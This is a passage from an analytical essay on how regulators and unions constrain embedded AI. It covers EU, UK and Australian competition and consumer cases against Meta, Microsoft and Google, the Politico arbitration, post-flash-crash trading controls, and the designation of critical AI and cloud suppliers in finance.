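| 24 December 2025 | Italy announces an order suspending the ban there |
| 15 January 2026 | The ban reaches assistants already on WhatsApp elsewhere in the EU |
| 4 March 2026 | Meta lets rivals back in for a fee |
| 9 June 2026 | The Commission orders free access |
| 23 November 2026 | Meta launches its agent Muse in the UK |
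| 9 December 2026 | The UK authority opens its own case |

Three weeks before existing assistants would have lost access to WhatsApp, the Italian Competition Authority ordered Meta to halt the terms barring rival AI chatbots. Meta called the order "fundamentally flawed", according to Reuters' *Italy watchdog orders Meta to halt WhatsApp terms barring rival AI chatbots* (2025). Elsewhere in the EU, rivals faced the ban or the fee for almost five months. In May, Meta also offered a month of free access, as Hancock reports in *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*.

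The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) treats the fee as equivalent in practice to the ban. The Commission gave Meta five working days to restore the terms that had applied before October 2025, with a fine of up to 10% of yearly turnover if it did not comply. The Commission had issued only one other interim order under the same 2003 regulation.

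Meta said it would appeal, and complained that the Commission was letting OpenAI and other very large companies use a paid product for free. Chan (2026), in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, also quotes the EU's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, as saying that competitors could not sustain the fee, though she gave no details. Meta's complaint has some merit. It charged assistants for conversations on WhatsApp until November 2024, and Luzia grew quickly while paying, so a fee does not have to shut rivals out. But a fee is harder to trust when the company setting it competes with those who pay it. In its full decision, published in October, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments about the fee, the technical strain and whether rivals needed WhatsApp, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

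The order lasts until the Commission finishes its investigation, or until June 2029 at the latest. Italy closed its own case after the Commission extended the EU investigation to Italy in April, as MLex's *Italy drops Meta AI probe; EU takes over case* (2026) reports.

The two interim orders gave rivals a way to reach WhatsApp's users again, but neither required Meta to let people remove Meta AI if they wanted no assistant.

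The order also applies only in the EU and a few neighbouring countries in its single market. When Meta launched Muse in Britain, it withdrew access from some competing agents, according to the country's Competition and Markets Authority, or CMA (2026). Sixteen days after the launch, the CMA opened an investigation under the Competition Act 1998 and told Meta that it was inclined to impose its own interim measures. Meta replied that people could get AI from many other places and that the CMA had "no reason" to intervene, according to AP's *Meta faces a UK investigation into restrictions for third-party AI agents* (2026). The CMA has not yet decided whether Meta broke the law.

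### Copilot in Microsoft 365

In Australia, the dispute was about a bundled price. In October 2024, Microsoft added its Copilot assistant to the Personal and Family versions of Microsoft 365 and raised the annual price from A$109 to A$159 for Personal and from A$139 to A$179 for Family.

A year later the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) took Microsoft to court. It alleged that Microsoft had misled about 2.7 million subscribers by telling them they had to accept Copilot at the higher price or cancel. They had a third choice, a "Classic" plan without Copilot at the old price, but the ACCC said subscribers saw it only if they began to cancel.

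Bundling makes it difficult to tell whether customers want the AI. Suppose a subscriber would pay up to A$200 a year for Word, Excel and storage, and nothing for Copilot. If she must either pay A$159 or cancel, she pays, and Microsoft gains a Copilot customer who never wanted it. If she knows about the Classic plan, she pays A$109. If all 2.7 million subscribers had paid the increase, they would have spent an extra A$108 million to A$135 million a year.

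The ACCC relied on consumer law, which forbids companies from misleading customers, and asked the Federal Court for penalties and redress. Within two weeks, before any judge had ruled, Microsoft apologised, told subscribers about the Classic plan, said it could have been clearer about it, and offered to refund the difference to those who switched.

A law against misleading people can make a company reveal an alternative, but it does not oblige the company to create one. The ACCC had a case because Microsoft offered the Classic plan, which did not include Copilot, and had not mentioned it. If Microsoft had never offered a plan without Copilot, "accept or cancel" would have accurately described the choice.

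### Publishers and Google's AI search

The businesses bargaining with Google were those that supply content to its AI. Google's AI Overviews answer a search with a summary drawn from websites, which gives readers less reason to visit those sites. A publisher could keep its content out of the summaries by blocking the program Google uses to read its site, but its pages would then disappear from ordinary search results too. It could also forbid Google to show excerpts, but its links in ordinary results would then appear without the text beneath them.

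In October 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave Google "strategic market status" in search. This status lets the CMA set rules for Google specifically, called conduct requirements, without first proving that it broke the law. In January 2026 the CMA proposed a requirement that would let publishers keep their content out of AI Overviews and similar features while staying in search. Google would also have to credit its sources properly. Google replied that it was exploring such a control, but that any new control must not make search fragmented or confusing.

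An opt-out helps most when a publisher has something nobody else has. Suppose ten newspapers report the same train crash and one opts out. Google can write its summary from the other nine, and the tenth loses whatever readers the summary would have sent it. If all ten withdrew, the summary would be much worse and Google would have a reason to offer them something, but rivals who agree to withhold a product may break competition law. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest the law could require negotiations. These would deal with this problem better than a separate opt-out for each newspaper.

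### What these powers leave out

The authorities were concerned with how AI reaches people and on what terms. They could seek a choice of assistants, honest information about prices, access for rivals, or a way to withhold content, but these measures do not determine how an assistant behaves once somebody is using it.

A WhatsApp user who gets bad medical advice from Meta AI can ask Luzia instead, but only if she suspects the advice is bad. A subscriber can know exactly what Copilot costs without knowing how often it makes mistakes in spreadsheets. A newspaper can keep its own articles out of an AI summary, but it cannot correct a false summary based on someone else's articles.

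More choice can make oversight harder. If WhatsApp had ten assistants from different developers instead of one, a regulator would have ten developers to question, each with its own logs and updates. Meta could remove a rival assistant that started sending people scams, but the Commission would have to work out whether Meta was protecting its users or getting rid of a competitor.

Other laws address part of this problem. When Muse launched, the CMA issued a statement on how consumer protection law applies to AI products. It has also published tips with Britain's data protection regulator for people considering using an agent. The tips leave much of the checking to individual users, who are badly placed to do it.

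### A union agreement at Politico

Workers can bargain more directly over how AI behaves, because their employer needs their labour and they can withhold it together. The PEN Guild, the union for journalists at the American news organisation Politico, negotiated a contract with rules on AI. The company had to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI that would materially affect the journalists' jobs. If it used AI to gather news, people had to oversee it, and the results had to meet Politico's ethical standards.

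Politico then published live AI-written summaries during two political events in 2024, and later launched a tool that wrote reports for paying subscribers. The union complained that it had received no proper notice and that the AI made errors no editor would have let a reporter publish. Politico argued that the report tool was not part of the newsroom's work. In November 2025 an arbitrator found that Politico had broken the contract over both products.

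The ruling is good evidence that such a clause can bind a company. An outsider compared what the AI had written with the promised standard and held the employer to it. None of the four competition and consumer authorities did that. Politico remained bound by its promise even though it had split the work between the newsroom and another department, contrary to what the problem of many hands might suggest.

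But the effect was slow, because the arbitrator ruled more than a year after the first summaries appeared, long after people had read them. The ruling also doesn't show that Politico's AI became more accurate. A better test would compare error rates before and after the ruling, and at similar publishers without such a contract.

An employer that buys embedded AI may also struggle to keep a promise like Politico's. Suppose the haulage company agreed to give its staff 60 days' notice of new AI, but the integrator gave its customers only 30 days' notice of updates. Every update that included new AI would put the company in breach of its agreement, unless it could keep the new feature switched off for 30 days after the update arrived. The staff would therefore depend on the company first negotiating suitable terms with the integrator. Job applicants would have no say, because they are not employees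 and no union negotiates for them.

### The counterparty on each side

Each of these disputes involved a company that could agree terms for embedded AI and keep to them, although the pessimists argue that nobody can. Meta, Microsoft, Google and Politico each received a demand and could change their products or terms, as Anthropic could in its talks with the Pentagon. WhatsApp's users and Microsoft's subscribers lacked an organisation on their side strong enough to get an answer. This fits the private-power view better than the claim that control has vanished.

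Regulators only partly fill this gap. Union members can vote on what to demand and reject the resulting deal, but WhatsApp's users cannot instruct the Commission, which acts on the harms that competition law recognises. Regulators also have to win the same argument in each jurisdiction. Meta restricted rival agents in Britain less than six months after the Commission had ordered it to stop a similar practice in the EU.

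Of the powers used in these cases, conduct requirements seem the most promising for users who want to refuse AI altogether. The CMA can impose them without proving an offence, and they can cover users' choices as well as rivals' access. It might, for example, require a dominant platform to provide a working off switch, or to publish how often its assistant gives wrong answers. Before doing this for WhatsApp, the CMA would have to investigate Meta separately and give it the status it gave Google.

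## Supervising shared suppliers and trading venues in finance

Each competition authority could send its demands to one company. A stock market is one of the closest existing matches for the system the pessimists describe, because its thousands of trading programs belong to different firms and nobody controls their combined behavior. Regulators have still created points of control in it.

### The flash crash of 2010

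On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed within minutes and then recovered most of the loss. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was nearly 1,000 points, or about 9%, below the previous day's close.

Staff of the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published their explanation almost five months later. A fund manager had set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its selling rate at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

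An automatic check at the futures exchange then paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, futures prices steadied and began to rise. The pause didn't cover individual shares, and some of those reached their most extreme prices in the minutes that followed, selling for a penny or $100,000. The New York Stock Exchange had its own rule for slowing trade in a falling share, but orders could go to other exchanges that had no such rule. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

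In 2015 US prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders he meant to cancel. People still disagree about how much he contributed. The exchange had been able to pause trading without knowing about Sarao, the fund manager's program or any other trader's program.

### Price limits and broker checks

From June 2010, US exchanges paused trading in certain shares for five minutes if the price moved 10% within five minutes. In 2013 they began replacing this with "limit up-limit down", which prevents trades at extreme prices. Every venue has to refuse trades outside a band around the share's average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies the band is 5% either way for most of the day. If a share has averaged $50, nobody can sell it below $47.50, even if a faulty program offers it for a penny. If the market stays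 stuck at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses on all venues.

In November 2010, the SEC adopted a rule requiring brokers to run automatic checks on orders before they reach the market. Some brokers had been letting customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name, without screening them. The checks must block orders that would take a customer over a preset credit limit or the broker over a capital limit, and orders that look like mistakes because of their price, size or repetition. The broker must control these checks itself, and its chief executive must certify them each year.

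### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The rule had been in force for about a year when Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US shares, lost more than $460 million on the morning of 1 August 2012.

According to the SEC's 2013 order, a technician had copied new code to seven of Knight's eight order-routing servers and missed the last one. The eighth still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the setting that switched it on. Knight had since moved the code that counted the shares already traded, so the function didn't stop when an order was filled. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails about an error before the market opened, but nobody had set these up as alerts. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven updated servers,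 which made all eight run the old function.

Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it hadn't meant to sell. The account where these positions built up had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could stop orders. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so they would have reached the limit in roughly the first second.

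Knight's loss is therefore strong evidence that a control has to be connected to whatever it controls, though it does little to discredit the rule itself. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in the agency's first case under the rule. The SEC didn't need to decide which programmer or technician was most to blame, because the rule already made the broker responsible for its orders.

### Why these controls need no knowledge of the programs

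An exchange doesn't know whether an order comes from a pension fund's clerk, a simple formula or a language model, but it can spot dangerous behaviour from the prices and quantities of the orders. Every order includes these in a standard form and has to pass through a broker and a venue. Pausing trading for a few minutes usually does little harm compared with the damage it may prevent.

These conditions are hard to find elsewhere. The haulage company's rejection letters don't pass through an exchange, and no figure on them would show that the match list had gone wrong. Even in markets, the controls miss a lot. Price limits can't detect a manipulator who works within the permitted band or show whether a share is worth its price.

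Crude rules can also create problems. On 24 August 2015, the limit up-limit down rule paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. Many of these were exchange-traded funds, whose prices depend on the shares they hold, and traders struggled to value a fund when some of its holdings had stopped trading. The exchanges later adjusted the rules.

An AI agent that trades shares faces the same limits as any other program, even if people barely understand it. But in a survey of British financial firms described in DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), no more than 9% used agents for sensitive tasks such as executing trades, making payments or approving customer outcomes, or expected to within a year. Most AI in finance does other work, and much of it comes from outside suppliers.

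### How much of the AI comes from outside

That survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), was the fourth the Bank has run with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 answered the full set of questions.

| Share of reported AI systems supplied by third parties | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All systems | 17% | 33% | 39% |
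| Systems that firms rated as highly material | – | 35% | 53% |

UK financial firms now buy from outside suppliers more than half of the AI systems they consider most important. Wraight (2026) notes in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* that highly material systems fell from 16% of all reported systems to about 7%, although their number rose. The total number of reported systems must therefore have more than doubled, and the number of highly material systems from outside suppliers must have grown by more than half. Part of that growth could come from a change in which firms answered, and the regulators warn against comparing the years too directly.

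Only 24% of respondents said they had deep knowledge of their third-party AI, compared with 77% for systems they had built themselves. To compensate, 81% relied on contracts and vendors' assurances. Their position looks much like that of a hospital that hasn't tested its vendor's sepsis model. Some 94% of firms that completed the full survey had firm-wide AI policies or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring.

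The three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of the supplier relationships that firms reported. This figure doesn't measure how much work each supplier does or how many banks use the same model. Raconteur's *Banking on AI resilience* cites minutes from a Bank of England group on AI that attribute the concentration to "underlying characteristics of AI provision", particularly for models and computing power. If that is right, competition alone is unlikely to remove the concentration.

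### How one supplier's trouble reaches many firms

Weistroffer's *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (2026), a paper for the European Central Bank (ECB), examines how this dependence could affect the whole financial system. According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), the paper found that the same technology can expose institutions to shared risks even when they use it for different tasks.

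Suppose one bank uses a model to score loan applications, a second uses it to spot fraud, and an asset manager uses it to summarise news. The developer releases an update that makes the model overestimate the risks in road haulage. The first bank turns down a haulage company's loan application, the second holds up payments from the company's customers, and the asset manager sells hauliers' bonds. Each institution might see a small change in its own results and look for the cause in its own data. A supervisor who compared only the banks' loan-scoring systems would find one user of the model and miss the other two.

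An outage spreads more simply. Suppose each of 100 banks loses its AI for 1% of the year, or about 88 hours. If they use separate suppliers that fail independently, on average one bank is affected at any moment, and the chance of ten being affected at once is less than one in a million. If they all use the same supplier, all 100 lose the AI for the same 88 hours. Each bank's risk assessment would contain the same 1% in both cases, so adding up the assessments wouldn't reveal the difference. This is the best reason to supervise the supplier directly.

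The off switch that reassures people who hold the supplier view also creates some of this risk. UK Finance, a trade body for banks, warns that shutting down a shared service as a precaution could disrupt several firms at once. Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable in June was such a shutdown, though a government order caused it.

Other authorities have reached similar conclusions. The Bank of England said in its November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that AI was deepening interconnections across the financial system through common technologies and providers. The foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) lists heavy reliance on a small cluster of suppliers among the factors that amplify operational risk. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Martin, 2026) reports that Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board, an international body that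 monitors such risks, told firms and technology suppliers to prepare for simultaneous disruption through shared technology.

Most of this is reasoning about what could happen, and none of it describes a financial crisis that a shared AI supplier has already caused. Weistroffer's paper calls for better data on AI use, stronger oversight of critical suppliers, and changes to market safeguards.

### How designation works

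A government can designate a supplier as critical, which lets financial supervisors deal with it directly instead of only through its customers. In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has allowed this since January 2025.

Financial firms have to keep registers of their contracts with technology suppliers. Three European authorities, for banking, insurance and securities markets, use these registers to identify the suppliers the sector depends on. They consider how far a supplier's failure would affect the financial system, whether important institutions use it for critical tasks, and how easily customers could replace it. A supplier with small contracts can therefore be listed if many banks need it for something essential. The authorities published their first list in November 2025. It has 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft.

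Each designated supplier gets a lead overseer, which can demand information, investigate, inspect and make recommendations. But the overseer has limited means of enforcement. DORA allows fines for obstructing it but not for rejecting its recommendations. A fine can reach 1% of average daily worldwide turnover per day for up to six months, or about 0.5% of a year's turnover in total. By comparison, the Commission threatened Meta with a fine of up to 10%.

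If a supplier ignores a recommendation, the overseer can make this public, and as a last resort national supervisors can tell banks to suspend the service. That threat is credible only if the banks have a fallback, because ordering a country's banks off their main cloud provider at short notice could cause the disruption the law is meant to prevent.

In Britain, the Treasury has designated the European or British arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle for oversight. The Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA began overseeing them on 13 July 2026. PYMNTS's *UK Regulators Put Big Cloud Under Bank-Style Oversight* (2026) describes this as direct scrutiny of the companies that run much of banks' technology. The British regulators can write binding rules for these suppliers and give them directions, so they have more formal power than their EU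 counterparts.

In both systems, banks stay responsible for choosing and managing their suppliers. Designation adds a second overseer without relieving the first.

### The American route

The United States has no public list of this kind. The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets federal banking agencies regulate and examine work that an outside company does for a bank as if the bank did it itself. This matters most for core banking providers, whose software keeps the record of customers' accounts, deposits and loans. Many small banks rely on one of a few such companies. One of the largest, FIS, is also on the EU's list.

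In November 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, asked community banks what problems they had with core providers and what the OCC might do about them. The request for comments creates no duties, but it focuses on the weak position of small customers, which the European designation rules mostly don't address. A community bank is in much the same position as the haulage company. Its core provider can add an AI feature for hundreds of banks in one release, and the bank would have to move every account to change provider.

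McKenzie (2026), in *Banks are outsourcing their AI strategies to their vendors*, an opinion piece in American Banker, shares Frimpong's concern about banks being responsible for vendors' AI whose workings they cannot see, and wants them to ask those vendors hard questions. A large bank may get answers, but a small one would do better if an examiner asked on behalf of all the vendor's customers.

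### Bringing in the AI developers

The EU and British lists cover the largest hosts but no specialist AI developers, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Overseers can lack authority over a developer even when its host is designated. If a bank uses Anthropic's model through Amazon's cloud, overseers can examine whether Amazon keeps the service running, but Anthropic decides whether to retrain or withdraw the model.

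European officials have now suggested this may change. At a conference in Paris on 2 December, Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight work under DORA, indicated that AI companies had expressed interest in entering the framework. Officials there thought specialist developers were likely to meet the criteria in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026), but they gave no timetable and designated no companies. PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) also says direct EU oversight could eventually happen.

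The UK House of Commons Treasury Committee has pressed for faster action, asking the government to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). The July designations covered the cloud companies.

Supervisors can ask questions before a supplier is designated. UK Finance notes that the Bank of England also expects resilience from important technology suppliers that have not been designated. But regulators have to work mainly through the banks to oversee those companies.

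### A service that stays up but decides badly

Suppose the bank does consider the haulage company's loan application, but the model it bought wrongly gives low scores to firms with seasonal income. The model returns results in half a second, never goes offline and recovers perfectly in every test. The British regime is limited to resilience, as Wraight points out, so an overseer could give the supplier the highest rating while the bank refused sound borrowers for years.

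The bank is supposed to catch such errors, and its own supervisor can ask whether it has. But 54% of respondents to the Bank of England survey cited difficulty applying model risk management principles to vendors' models. The European Systemic Risk Board (2025) puts the difficulty of monitoring AI first among the features that can worsen systemic risk, ahead of concentration. Designation addresses concentration much better than it addresses the difficulty of monitoring.

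The two problems overlap when a supplier changes its model. British rules already require designated suppliers to manage changes to their services, because careless updates cause outages. Supervisors could use the same rules to ask a developer to give notice before it replaces a model, let customers run the old and new versions side by side for a period, and let them return to the old version. Each bank would then have a chance to discover if the new model treats seasonal firms differently, and supervisors would not have to judge individual loans.

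### Parent companies abroad

Most of the largest suppliers are American. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that some EU subsidiaries are on the Dora list, but that regulators' control over cloud providers could be limited. A subsidiary can answer letters and open its local offices to inspectors, while engineers at the parent company decide how the service works.

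DORA tries to deal with this by requiring a designated supplier from outside the EU to set up a subsidiary there if banks are to keep using it. Overseers can inspect premises in another country only if the supplier agrees and that country's authorities don't object. European and British authorities signed an agreement in January 2026 to cooperate on overseeing critical suppliers, which should help when both are questioning the same subsidiary, but it doesn't bind US authorities.

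The Fable shutdown shows the limit of these arrangements. If Anthropic had been on the DORA list in June, its overseer could have asked for a plan for sudden withdrawal and checked whether banks had tested it, but the overseer couldn't have cancelled an American export order. The objection is therefore right about control over the supplier, though designation could still have reduced the damage to customers.

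### Whether designation protects the largest suppliers

Designation costs a supplier money, and a large supplier can spread that cost over more customers. Banks may also treat designation as a sign of quality and avoid smaller suppliers that no supervisor has inspected. British rules forbid suppliers from presenting designation as an endorsement, but a cautious purchasing department may still see it as one.

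Andries's remark that AI companies want to join is consistent with this worry. A company rarely asks for supervision unless it expects some benefit, though the benefit might be only that it answers one set of questions instead of hundreds from separate banks, rather than a commercial advantage. But small suppliers avoid this supervision entirely, because the criteria select companies whose failure would affect the system, and banks had already concentrated their business on a few cloud providers before either list existed.

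The technology trade association techUK wants more competition and choice of supplier in AI and cloud computing, according to Business Quarter's *Financial firms face growing AI dependencies* (2026). Supervisors could help by making designated suppliers prove that customers can leave with their data, prompts and test results. This would support competition and also leave banks better prepared for a supplier's failure.

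There is little evidence yet on whether designation entrenches suppliers, because the EU list is a year old and British oversight began in July. The Bank of England's survey offers a baseline: three companies held 79% of cloud and computing relationships. The survey has come out every two years since 2022, so the 2028 edition could show whether that share has grown.
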